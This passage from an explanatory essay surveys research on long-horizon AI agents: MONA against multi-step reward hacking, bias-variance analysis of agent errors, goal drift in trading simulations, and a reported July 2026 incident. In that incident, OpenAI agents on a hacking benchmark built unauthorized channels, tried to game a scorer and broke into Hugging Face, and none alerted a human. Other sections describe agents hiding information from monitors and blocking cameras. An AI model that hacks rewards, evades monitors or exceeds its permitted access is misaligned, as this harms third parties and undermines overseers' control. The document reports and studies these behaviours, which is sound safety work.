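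METR has since added much longer tasks to its tests, along with some that call for judgement, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential progress on some abilities and weaker results where judgement matters. When models designed new evaluations of AI, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

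One explanation for this is that developers can easily use reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a computer can check, and models improve most at what developers train them to do. One could also read it as support for Christiano, since models do best when somebody else has spelled out the target, but the first explanation is simpler.

Another measurement gives more direct evidence about where a lasting target could be. Models normally write out their reasoning before they answer. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests them without it on 43 benchmarks, and puts the 50% horizon of models such as GPT-5.5 at about three minutes of human time. If models need written reasoning for anything longer, then most of what connects the steps of an hours-long task is in text that people can inspect. This is reassuring about elaborate secret plans, provided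 the written reasoning is honest, but less so about a slight tendency that affects every answer, because that requires no planning.

### Rewarding each step by itself

During the 2023 debate, one commenter sketched a way to train an AI system for six-month projects without rewarding it for their outcomes. A person would rate how useful each hour of work seemed for the project. The system would then learn to do what the rater expects to help, which may be quite different from learning to pursue the final result.

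In *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a method of this kind at Google DeepMind. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. The office plans that cancelled the backup generator and then made the power supply interruptible had the same structure.

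In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action at step *i* that leads to the highest expected total of

*r*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *r*ₜ

where each *r* is the reward at one step and *t* is the last step. (Developers often give later rewards less weight.) An early action therefore gets credit for everything it makes possible later. MONA removes the later rewards and puts an overseer's judgement in their place:

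*r*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ

The approval, *a*ᵢ, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer may be a person, a group of people or another model, but must judge the action before seeing where it leads. Farquhar and colleagues show that training then gives the agent no incentive to influence later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to make the current step look good to the overseer.

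The experiment compared the two methods in three settings. In the first two, the methods used the same rewards, so they differed only in whether the second step's reward counted toward the first step.

**Writing tests and then code.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for a solution, and then wrote the solution. Another model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. The solution's main reward was the share of those ten tests that it passed.

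Suppose a varied set of tests and a trivial set are both entirely correct, so each earns 0.1. The agent's code passes 60% of the varied tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the varied set with 0.7 and the trivial set with 1.1, so it favours trivial tests. MONA credits both sets with 0.1, so it favours neither.

The experiment's results roughly matched this arithmetic. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent, given a list-sorting problem, wrote the same test ten times using an already sorted list, then submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's code sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more reward, but MONA's solutions did better on separate, high-quality tests. The setting is rather artificial, because the researchers had told the model to be a "bad programmer" so that training had something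 to improve.

In the loan application task, the agent rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. The agent received +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

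MONA came close to 0.4, and ordinary training exceeded it. A monitor that penalized any mention of nationality, on a scale up to 1, gave both agents penalties below 0.002. The ordinarily trained agent had learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its performance dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed the same. These results held over five runs.

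A test with a separate, untrained model making the decisions showed how the steps had become linked. Early in training, the ordinary agent's summaries swayed that model about as much as the agent. Later they worked better on the agent, which had learned to read its own hints. The monitor probably didn't cause the secrecy. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still hid the information.

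In a small grid world called Camera Dropbox, an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for each move. The game ended when a camera saw a box go in, so the designers expected the agent to deliver one box. But the agent could first block the camera with a box and then deliver both. Even if this took all 50 permitted moves, the agent would score 1.5, more than it could without blocking the camera.

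Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while MONA agents, which looked one step ahead, didn't. A version with a neural network showed the same difference on average over ten runs of each method. MONA also corrected a network that began by always blocking the camera, so it can undo this behavior as well as prevent it.

A fourth setting gave no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding, including hiding their spending limits in the amounts they bid, but always went back to competing. Rewarding a whole sequence makes joint strategies worthwhile, but training may not find a stable one.

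### What the method costs

An agent trained with MONA can learn a surprising move only if the overseer sees its value. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have produced it, because an overseer would have had no reason to approve. By design, MONA will usually earn less of the measured reward than ordinary training. They recommended it for future systems whose strategies people can't evaluate, but not for the systems of early 2025, for which they thought better monitoring would be enough.

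The overseer's foresight needn't be perfect. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers added random errors to the approval, and the agent could still learn the intended behaviour. When the errors were large, it had to look several steps ahead to do so, which also brought it closer to the point where it would benefit from blocking the camera. The errors averaged zero, so the experiment provides little evidence about an overseer who always errs in the same direction.

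MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. An agent could write code that recognizes the expected tests and returns the right answers without solving the problem. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough to evaluate and too small to do unacceptable harm. For a very capable system, the steps might have to be very small.

There has been little independent testing. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a preprint, confirms the contrast between the two methods using the researchers' published code. It also adds ways of learning the approval instead of calculating it from a known good policy, which matters in practice because nobody has such a policy for the tasks where people would most want MONA. Its experiments are still limited to a grid world with two boxes.

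### The overseer's objective

The steps in MONA have a common objective, which is whatever the overseer is trying to accomplish. MONA therefore doesn't support the view that steps without a common objective are safe, even though training never rewards one step for what another achieves and the joint strategies disappear.

A theorem in *MONA* shows that short-sighted steps can add up to the strongest possible optimization if the overseer supplies all the foresight. Suppose the overseer knows, for every situation, how much reward the best possible agent would go on to collect, and sets the approval equal to that amount. The action with the highest sum of immediate reward and approval is then also the best action for the whole task, so an agent that looks only one step ahead will perform as well as any agent could. If the approval instead reflects how well a human expert would do from that point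 on, the agent will do at least as well as the expert.

The theorem also implies that short-sightedness alone doesn't make the method safe. If the Camera Dropbox overseer had perfectly predicted the points the game would award and based its approval on them, MONA would have taught the agent to block the camera. MONA avoided this because the researchers calculated the approval from a policy that delivers one box.

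The loan experiment confirmed that much depends on how approval is determined. When the researchers based approval on the decision an untrained model made from each summary, the agent soon learned to sway that model through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of possible overseers, from one who approves only steps toward a plan they could finish themselves to one who plays out the whole task and rewards each step for the result, which is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning. Basing approval on a prediction market would also be unsafe, because traders who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why it worked.

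MONA removes the incentive for combinations of steps whose value the overseer can't foresee. This is a real gain, since someone inspecting single steps would miss those combinations. But MONA doesn't limit how far the steps can go in a direction the overseer approves of, even mistakenly. An error that the overseer makes at every step would accumulate, as a shared error did over rounds of reward models.

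The method also addresses only the incentives that training creates. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model might pursue a multi-step hack that its training never rewarded, for instance if developers had given it a lasting character with its own aims. If Soares is right that a system's real target can differ from the one developers trained for, approving its steps one at a time would help only as far as the overseer could tell which steps served the wrong target.

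## Language-model agents on long tasks: scatter between runs and goal drift within them

When an agent fails at a long task, it may have worked steadily toward the wrong result, or its steps may have served no particular result. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which kind of failure is more common, and whether the balance changes as tasks get longer and models more capable. Their research, done in a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic, started a dispute, partly because they measured how much a model's errors vary between repeated attempts rather than how well the steps of one attempt fit together.

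### Dividing errors into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues gave a model the same task at least 30 times. The attempts differed because a language model picks its words partly at random, and because some of the prompts contained different worked examples. They then divided the average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average attempt and the right result. Variance measures how widely the attempts scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if all of its error comes from variance.

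Suppose a model writes the same piece of software 30 times, and a test passes in 24 of the attempts. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average score is 0.8. The error is 0.2, since a fifth of the attempts fail. The average is 0.2 short of a pass, so the squared bias is 0.04. The other 0.16 of the error is variance, so error-incoherence is 0.16/0.2 = 0.8. If the test passes in only 6 attempts, the variance is still 0.16 but the error is 0.8, so error-incoherence is 0.2.

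In both cases, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. This is always true for a single test, because a pass rate of *p* gives a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) and an error of 1 − *p*. Over many tests, error-incoherence is roughly the chance that a fresh attempt would pass a test that an earlier attempt failed, so it indicates how much retrying would help.

### Longer attempts and larger models

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. These models all date from mid-2025 or earlier and have since been followed by several newer generations. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 software repairs from the SWE-bench benchmark, and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. On one question about disconnection, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers almost every time, though Hägele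 and colleagues chose this example because its variance was among the highest.

Hägele and colleagues grouped the questions by how much reasoning they took and the software repairs by how many actions they took. Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, was higher in the groups with more reasoning or more actions.

One critic called this result trivial because harder tasks lead to more mistakes. But mistakes don't always add variance. A model that lacks a necessary fact may give the same wrong answer every time, which counts as bias, so the additional mistakes could have been mostly bias instead.

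Difficulty still confounds the comparison, because the questions that take the most reasoning are also the hardest. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the attempts at each question into those longer and those shorter than that question's median. The two halves were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. Another critic pointed out that the questions, rather than the models, might cause this difference. A short argument may be able to make only one or two of the four answers look plausible, while a long one can lead to any of them.

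Giving a model a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. So the length of the reasoning alone doesn't seem to cause the scatter. A model may reason for an unusually long time because it is unsure, and its uncertainty could also make its answers vary.

In the Qwen3 family, which went up to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell with model size on easy questions and tended to rise, though noisily, on the hardest ones. The Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but the Llama 3 models didn't show the rise on general knowledge.

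Changes in pass rates may explain some of this, because improvement can either raise or lower error-incoherence. On a hard question, a larger model might go from never being right to sometimes being right, which raises error-incoherence. On easy questions, it might go from usually right to always right, which lowers error-incoherence because most of its remaining errors would be on the few questions it never answers correctly.

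Averaging several answers to the same question also reduces variance. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged the probabilities in groups of *E* answers. The variance fell in proportion to 1/*E*, as theory predicts, and the bias stayed the same. For example, if single answers have a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16, averages of 16 answers have a variance of 0.01. Error-incoherence falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and most of the remaining error is common to all the answers, as with ensembles of reward models. But an agent acting in the world usually can't do this, because it can't undo its actions and start over 16 times before settling on an average.

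### Transformers that imitate an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues also ran a test in which they knew the objective exactly. They took a bowl-shaped function of four numbers, curved 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another. An ordinary optimization program descended it in small steps of equal length from 20,000 starting points. They then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict each step from the current position. The networks had 47,000 to 5 million parameters and read and wrote the positions as strings of digits, much as a language model handles text.

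After training, each network descended the bowl by itself for 2,048 steps, starting each prediction from the point its last one had reached. Larger networks ended closer to the bottom. Their bias fell much faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of their remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it reliably over a long sequence.

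The networks always chose their most probable prediction, so rerunning one from the same starting point would have produced the same path. The variance therefore came from differences between starting points. The large networks' steps must have been consistent enough to take them most of the way to the bottom. In this test, the networks with the highest error-incoherence were the best optimizers.

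Critics doubted that the test was good evidence about misaligned AI. They argued that the small networks had a large bias because they lacked ability, whereas the worry about advanced AI is that it will be able to do what people want but aim at something else. One of the researchers replied that trends measured in toy systems often continue in large ones, and that he trusted such trends more than thought experiments.

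### The dispute over what the results mean

In a blog post about the research, Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. For example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. But they add that if developers reward the wrong thing in training, more capable models will pursue it more reliably, and bias could come to dominate the error. They therefore recommend more research on reward hacking and on how developers specify goals.

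Much of the criticism concerned the first version's unqualified use of the word "incoherence", which readers could easily take to mean that a model's reasoning is muddled or that its actions undermine each other. The researchers accepted the criticism and renamed the measure "error-incoherence". They also softened some claims in the blog post and clarified that the measure describes only the make-up of a model's errors, not how many errors it makes or how consistent its successful attempts are.

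One critic described a model with a squared bias of one in a million and a variance of one in a thousand. Its error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, is almost 1, but it hardly ever fails, and a high share doesn't prevent it from carrying out a long plan. A researcher replied that this would still be better than error that comes mostly from bias, because the model's mistakes would differ between copies.

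The critic also said that the first version overstated the results on model size, since error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most of the experiments. The researcher answered that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, and the blog post now calls the relationship inconsistent. Another objection was that AI companies are working hard to make agents complete longer tasks, and growing time horizons show they are succeeding. The researcher replied that this work reduces the total error but does little to change how the remaining error divides into bias and variance.

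A model that behaves well during tests so that it can act differently later is harder to fit into this scheme. The researcher argued that its failures would count as bias because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. But they would be counted as bias only if somebody measured them, and during the tests the model might make only a few scattered mistakes.

A defender of the research argued that it might still bear on misalignment. A very capable system with a wrong aim would know how to achieve that aim and would do so every time, so its failures should be consistent, and scattered failures are some evidence against such a system. The defender also considered a system that picks a different aim in each run, but thought it would be unstable because it would probably lose track of its aim and pick another.

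### Runs that scatter without wandering

If such a system were stable, it would have the highest possible error-incoherence, even though all its steps within a run served one aim. Suppose an agent should leave things as they are, but in each run it takes 100 steps of equal length away from the starting point. The table compares four ways it could do this.

| What the runs do | Distance from the start after 100 steps | Agreement between steps (ρ) | Error-incoherence |
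|---|---|---|---|
| All go straight in the same direction | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Each goes straight in its own random direction | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| All repeat the same aimless path | about 10 | about 0 | 0 |
| Each wanders at random | about 10 | about 0 | 1 |

In the second row, the steps within each run add up fully. The runs' directions cancel when we average them, so the bias is zero and all the error is variance. The fourth row has the same error-incoherence, but its steps hardly add up. We can't tell from an error-incoherence of 1 alone whether a typical run ends 10 or 100 units from where it should.

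To find out whether mild steps compound, we need to know whether the errors within one run push in the same direction. One of the researchers acknowledged that this is a separate question, which they hadn't studied.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers related to agents on long tasks, uses "coherence" for something closer to this. It calls an agent coherent if its actions stay consistent with a single evolving picture of its goal and plan. Experiments on goal drift test something similar by giving an agent a goal and recording what it does over many steps.

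### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage an investment fund in a simulated stock market. The instructions gave each model a goal, such as keeping the fund's carbon emissions low, and the market forced it to choose between low-emission and profitable stocks. Each step was one quarter of trading. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all now long out of date, with 20 random seeds in each condition.

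One goal drift score measured the difference between each run and an undisturbed one. If a model put 80% of its budget into stocks that suited its goal in the undisturbed run and 60% in the test, it scored 0.2. A separate score measured how far the model failed to sell stocks that no longer suited its goal.

In one experiment, the models received 30 steps of messages that favoured the opposite goal but never told them to change. For example, investors complained about the fund's direction, and news stories praised its competitors. When the instructions merely stated the goal, the models drifted from it whether it was profit (scores of 0.51 to 0.93) or low emissions (0.25 to 0.37). Most of the drift disappeared when the instructions told them to pursue only their assigned goal and completely ignore the other.

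That remedy wasn't enough when the models had to switch goals themselves. In another experiment, their ultimate goal was low emissions, but they had instructions to pursue profit first, until the fund reached a set target. The longer this first phase lasted, the worse the models were at returning to the ultimate goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed close to its goal even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. All the models tended to do worse at selling the stocks they already held than at choosing new ones.

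Arike and colleagues tested possible causes of goal drift. To check whether the instructions were too far back in the text, they replaced the first phase with a single token repeated to the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. They then kept the first phase but replaced the model's own messages and actions with random strings. The models did worse as the number of these meaningless examples grew, apparently because they copied the pattern of their earlier replies. Arike and colleagues consider this evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

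If agents do copy their own past actions, most of their steps in a run can serve the same goal even if the agents have no lasting goal. Suppose an agent can serve either of two goals at each step and chooses by copying a random earlier step, starting from a record with one example of each. Averaged over many runs, each goal gets half the steps. But after 100 steps, every division between the goals is equally likely, from all for one to all for the other. If the agent chose by coin toss instead, each goal would get between 40 and 60 steps in 96% of runs.

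If a step for one goal counts as +1 and a step for the other as −1, the average agreement between steps, ρ, is 1/3, far above the random-walk threshold of about 1/100 for a run of this length. One goal typically ends up about 58 steps ahead, compared with 10 if coin tosses decided each step. Which goal gets ahead depends on chance in the first few steps, so the runs vary widely even though the steps within each run largely agree.

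### Taking over another agent's goal drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiments with models from late 2025 and some older ones. The models included GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the last two both with and without extended reasoning. Newer models have since replaced most of these too. Each condition used 10 random seeds. Scores ran from 0, when the whole budget served the assigned goal, to 1, when it all served the other goal.

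Under 30 steps of pressure to abandon profit for low emissions, only GPT-4o mini drifted. The other models stayed at or very near zero.

Menon and colleagues then had each model take over a run from GPT-4o mini after 30 steps, when it had already drifted. The new model saw the whole record and made the next 10 decisions. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning, which had resisted the pressure when working alone, mostly continued in the wrong direction. Models with extended reasoning did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal. The results also varied a good deal between runs. All the takeovers began from the same GPT-4o mini run, so other records might have had a stronger or weaker effect.

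When agents take over tasks from each other or use each other's notes, a strong model can continue an error that a weaker one began, even if it passes every test that starts with no earlier work in the record.

In a similar test, GPT-4o mini had to follow one goal for 32 steps and then switch to another, and a new model replaced it 10 steps after the switch was due. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to a score of zero within 10 steps. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but they didn't sell the stocks GPT-4o mini had bought, so the error persisted in the portfolio.

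Menon and colleagues also changed the goal partway through a run, which is one way to test whether an agent has a lasting goal of its own. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, they edited its original instructions to make low emissions the goal, without announcing the change. The same model then continued for 10 steps under pressure to keep pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models reliably adopted the new goal, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit.

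Nearly every run followed one of the two goals completely, so agreement within a run was high whichever goal the model followed. The models that stayed with profit behaved as if they had a lasting goal, but the record of their earlier trades could have been enough to sustain that behavior. Menon and colleagues couldn't tell whether these models had missed the change in the instructions or had detected it but followed the record instead. Either way, an agent's own record can sustain an aim it picks up during a run, which weakens the argument that it will soon lose track of such an aim.

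Obedience to the original instructions didn't explain which models resisted continuing another model's errors. When a user message openly contradicted the assigned goal, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the goal every time. Qwen3-235B did so next most often, although it had often continued GPT-4o mini's errors. Menon and colleagues also tested models in a simulated hospital emergency room, with 5 seeds per condition, and found that the effect of earlier errors in the record depends heavily on the setting.

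### Errors that make further errors likelier

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that models become more likely to make mistakes when the text in front of them already contains mistakes they made earlier. The researchers gave each model the plan and all the knowledge it needed for a long task, so it only had to carry out the steps. Larger models carried out many more steps correctly, but size alone didn't reduce the effect of earlier errors. Letting the models reason before they answered reduced it.

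Calculations of how long an agent can work without failing often assume a constant error rate. Suppose instead that the rate starts at 1% per step and rises by one percentage point after each error. The agent then makes an average of 1.7 errors over 100 steps, compared with 1 at a constant rate, and about 19 over 300 steps, compared with 3. The chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 37% either way, because the rate doesn't rise until the first error. Since the best runs stay the same and the bad ones get much worse, the rising rate also increases the scatter between runs.

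However, errors can become more frequent without pointing the same way. An agent that makes arithmetic mistakes more and more often, some too high and some too low, is still on a random walk. Its errors compound in one direction only if each tends to repeat the last, as when an agent keeps buying the wrong kind of stock because it bought that kind before.

### Whether departures settle

Other research suggests that departures from a goal may reach a limit. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2, with 7 billion, which were small or older models even then. In one task, the models had to write exactly three bullet points in a formal tone while, over eight turns, a user made requests that increasingly conflicted with those instructions, such as to add personal anecdotes. In another, they played shop or airline customers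 with a particular aim.

At each turn, Dongre and colleagues measured the KL divergence between a model's probabilities for the next words and those of GPT-4.1, which had the original goal and the same conversation in front of it. The divergence went up and down but didn't keep growing. They then compared the divergence *D* at each turn with its change by the next turn, using a straight line:

change in *D* = *a* + *bD*

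If *b* is negative, divergence tends to fall when it is above −*a*/*b* and rise when it is below. For the smaller Llama model, this level was 20.4, and reminding the model of its goal at the fourth and seventh turns lowered it to 17.6. In some cases the model began to drift from its goal again after a reminder.

These results count against rapid, unlimited goal drift in such conversations, but they can't rule out slow drift. Random variation in the measurements alone can make *b* negative, because an unusually high reading is likely to be followed by a lower one. It could also hide slow growth over so few turns, just as it can hide a weak, steady pressure in a short fossil series. The divergence also includes lasting differences in style between a model and GPT-4.1, and it doesn't show in which direction a model has departed from its goal.

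The model's reliance on its context may explain why the conversations and the trading simulation differ. In a short conversation, the customer's aim stays in the context throughout and can bring the model back to it after an error. In the trading simulation, the context may contain dozens of earlier decisions that favour the wrong goal. These could lead the model to make similar decisions, each of which strengthens the pattern.

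Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, describe more recent agents that persist in one unproductive direction. One agent had to identify an actress and then find out something about her. Its first search identified her, but it ran three more searches about the same film before moving on. Each search looked reasonable because finding the actress was part of the task, but this temporary sub-goal had replaced the overall goal.

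Shen and colleagues trained a separate model to watch the agent and step in when it went off course. The model intervened less than once per task and raised the average score on seven question-answering benchmarks by 6.66 points. Without that training, the same kind of supervision added only 1.84 points.

They found a similar failure in a team of five agents with different roles. The agent that checked answers repeatedly rejected ones that were already good enough, so the other agents had to keep revising them. The checker served its own role consistently, at the expense of the team's goal. An untrained supervisor made the team perform worse, while the trained one raised the team's score by 5.34 points.

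## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by about 700 AI agents

Researchers had put those five agents into a team and given each a role. In July 2026 a far larger group formed by accident. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them, without anyone telling them to, went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

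OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside account. Two of the investigators work for METR and one for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent.

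### From a request for help to an attack

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures skill at breaking into software. In each task, the agent is given the name of a program and a security flaw in it, and has to use that flaw to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. On July 7, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, each in its own closed environment. Some of the usual safeguards were switched off so that the test would measure the agents' full ability. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

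Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the named flaw can't be used to break in. The test's designers put the share at 30% to 40%, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in a shared system where other agents could read it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages on this improvised message board.

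Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags, which let them cheat on every task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a model would check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the named flaw. Until July 11, they spent most of their joint work trying to get past this check. OpenAI wasn't running one, so an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag. As with the reward models, a shared error pushed all the agents in the same direction.

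Some agents looked for records of earlier ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scoring worked, and thought Hugging Face might have them. On the morning of July 11, one agent got into the company's systems. After a second agent confirmed the result, hundreds stopped what they were doing and joined in. By the afternoon, about 60% of the messages concerned the attack. The attack faded early on July 12, when a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. The agents had taken private data and gained control of parts of the company's systems, but apparently learned nothing that helped them with the scorer.

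### Why the agents joined

Each agent had instructions to use only a named flaw in one program, with a warning that any other approach would fail. OpenAI describes what the agents did as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. One continued anyway, reasoning that its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

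Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials in general | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
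| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main reason was to understand or reach the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records. Wijk and colleagues therefore conclude that wanting to understand the scoring seems to have driven the attack more than wanting to steal answers. The first public accounts had instead treated the search for answers as the main motive. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass, and OpenAI's August report still says that they tried to find solutions online.

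The two accounts overlap, because a record of an earlier attempt might contain both a solution and clues about the scoring. The counts are also rough. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the classifications closely, and they found that GPT-5.6 Sol was unreliable at this kind of work and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help. One agent that became an important coordinator wrote only that old logs might contain something new and that it had plenty of budget left to help the others.

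### How far their aims agreed

Most of the agents had different programs to break into, and one agent's pass didn't improve another's score. But they all expected the same kind of scorer to judge them, so a general way to fool it would have helped every agent with an impossible task. Their actions were therefore much more alike than their assignments, as with the forks where the same branch served unrelated goals.

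Some agents went beyond their own interest by volunteering for experiments that the group wanted but that would probably ruin the volunteer's own task. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left. Many volunteers thought they had nothing to lose, because they had already seen the calculated flag for their task and expected the imagined check to disqualify them for it. One with a very large budget left hesitated, then agreed after others pressed it, reasoning that its own prospects might already be close to zero. But the agents evidently still gave some weight to their own tasks. Another agent prepared an experiment on the scorer and deleted it minutes before submitting its work, because it judged the risk to its own score too high.

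Part of the agreement came from agents directing one another. One agent with a large budget sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed work on to others, and 9 of 30 agents picked at random had at some point received work that traced back to that one agent. Such direction explains the attack less well than it explains the earlier projects, since that agent wasn't one of the attack's main organizers and only 25 of the 100 agents that joined did so partly because of an assignment.

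### What the messages let them accumulate

The agents sent an average of about 58 messages or files each. A typical contribution was small, such as a test result, a piece of code or a warning about something that had failed. These contributions stayed on the board after the agents that made them had stopped. For example, the agent that started the board passed its notes to a new agent that had the same task and a far larger budget.

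Suppose a project needs three discoveries in order, and each agent has a 1% chance of making any one of them in the time it has. A lone agent has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three. Among 500 agents that can't communicate, the chance that at least one makes all three is about 0.05%. If they share every discovery, the chance that at least one makes the first is 99.3%. All 500 can then work on the next, so the group has a 98% chance of completing all three. Variation between runs, usually treated as error, becomes useful when every agent can build on one agent's lucky find. The calculation exaggerates the benefit for copies of one model, because an obstacle that stops one copy is likely to stop the others too.

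Sharing also let the agents learn about the scoring, which none could have done alone. An agent stops when it submits its work, so it never sees the scoring. Some agents left behind programs that would report to the board after the agents had stopped, and one of these programs revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

Much of the agents' effort achieved nothing. By July 13 they still had no general way past the check they imagined. They overwrote one another's files, argued about who had authority to proceed, and made confident but wrong predictions about when their environments would restart. Wijk and colleagues found it hard to tell how much of the coordination served the agents' goals and how much distracted from them.

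Deleting the messages didn't undo everything that had built up, because the habit of using improvised channels was by then part of the model. Agents in training had used a similar board since May. OpenAI wiped it on July 6, after the agents had taken over the system that held it, and two days later agents built a new one. The internal model had done some of its training while the earlier board existed, and OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded the use of such channels. Serious cases of unauthorized communication became sharply more common over one training run.

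Access could also outlast the agents that obtained it. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems.

### The agents that stayed out

About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the board never took part in the attack, but some of these had stopped running before it began, so the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started are a better sample. Over 90% of them joined, some perhaps only briefly.

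Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused outright. It realized that another agent was uploading harmful files, called this malicious and decided to avoid it. A few others set limits but kept going. One wouldn't restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from a hijacked account because it would manipulate a person, and the agent that proposed the plan dropped it.

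No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. Some of them wrote that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it, and none looked for a way. Some agents took their concerns to the board instead.

The tens of thousands of agents that never used the board are harder to interpret. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason longer were more likely to use it, so many of the others may have finished or run out of budget before they came across it.

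### One target or a common means

This case can be used to argue that steps add up only when they share an objective. The agents came together because they were all taking one test, with the same kind of target and, they believed, the same judge. OpenAI's figures seem to support this. No model had solved 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, though the 198 unsolved tasks make up only 22% of the test. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that could pass honestly had little use for a general cheat. But agents with hard tasks also work for longer, which gives them more time to find a board, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of a common target.

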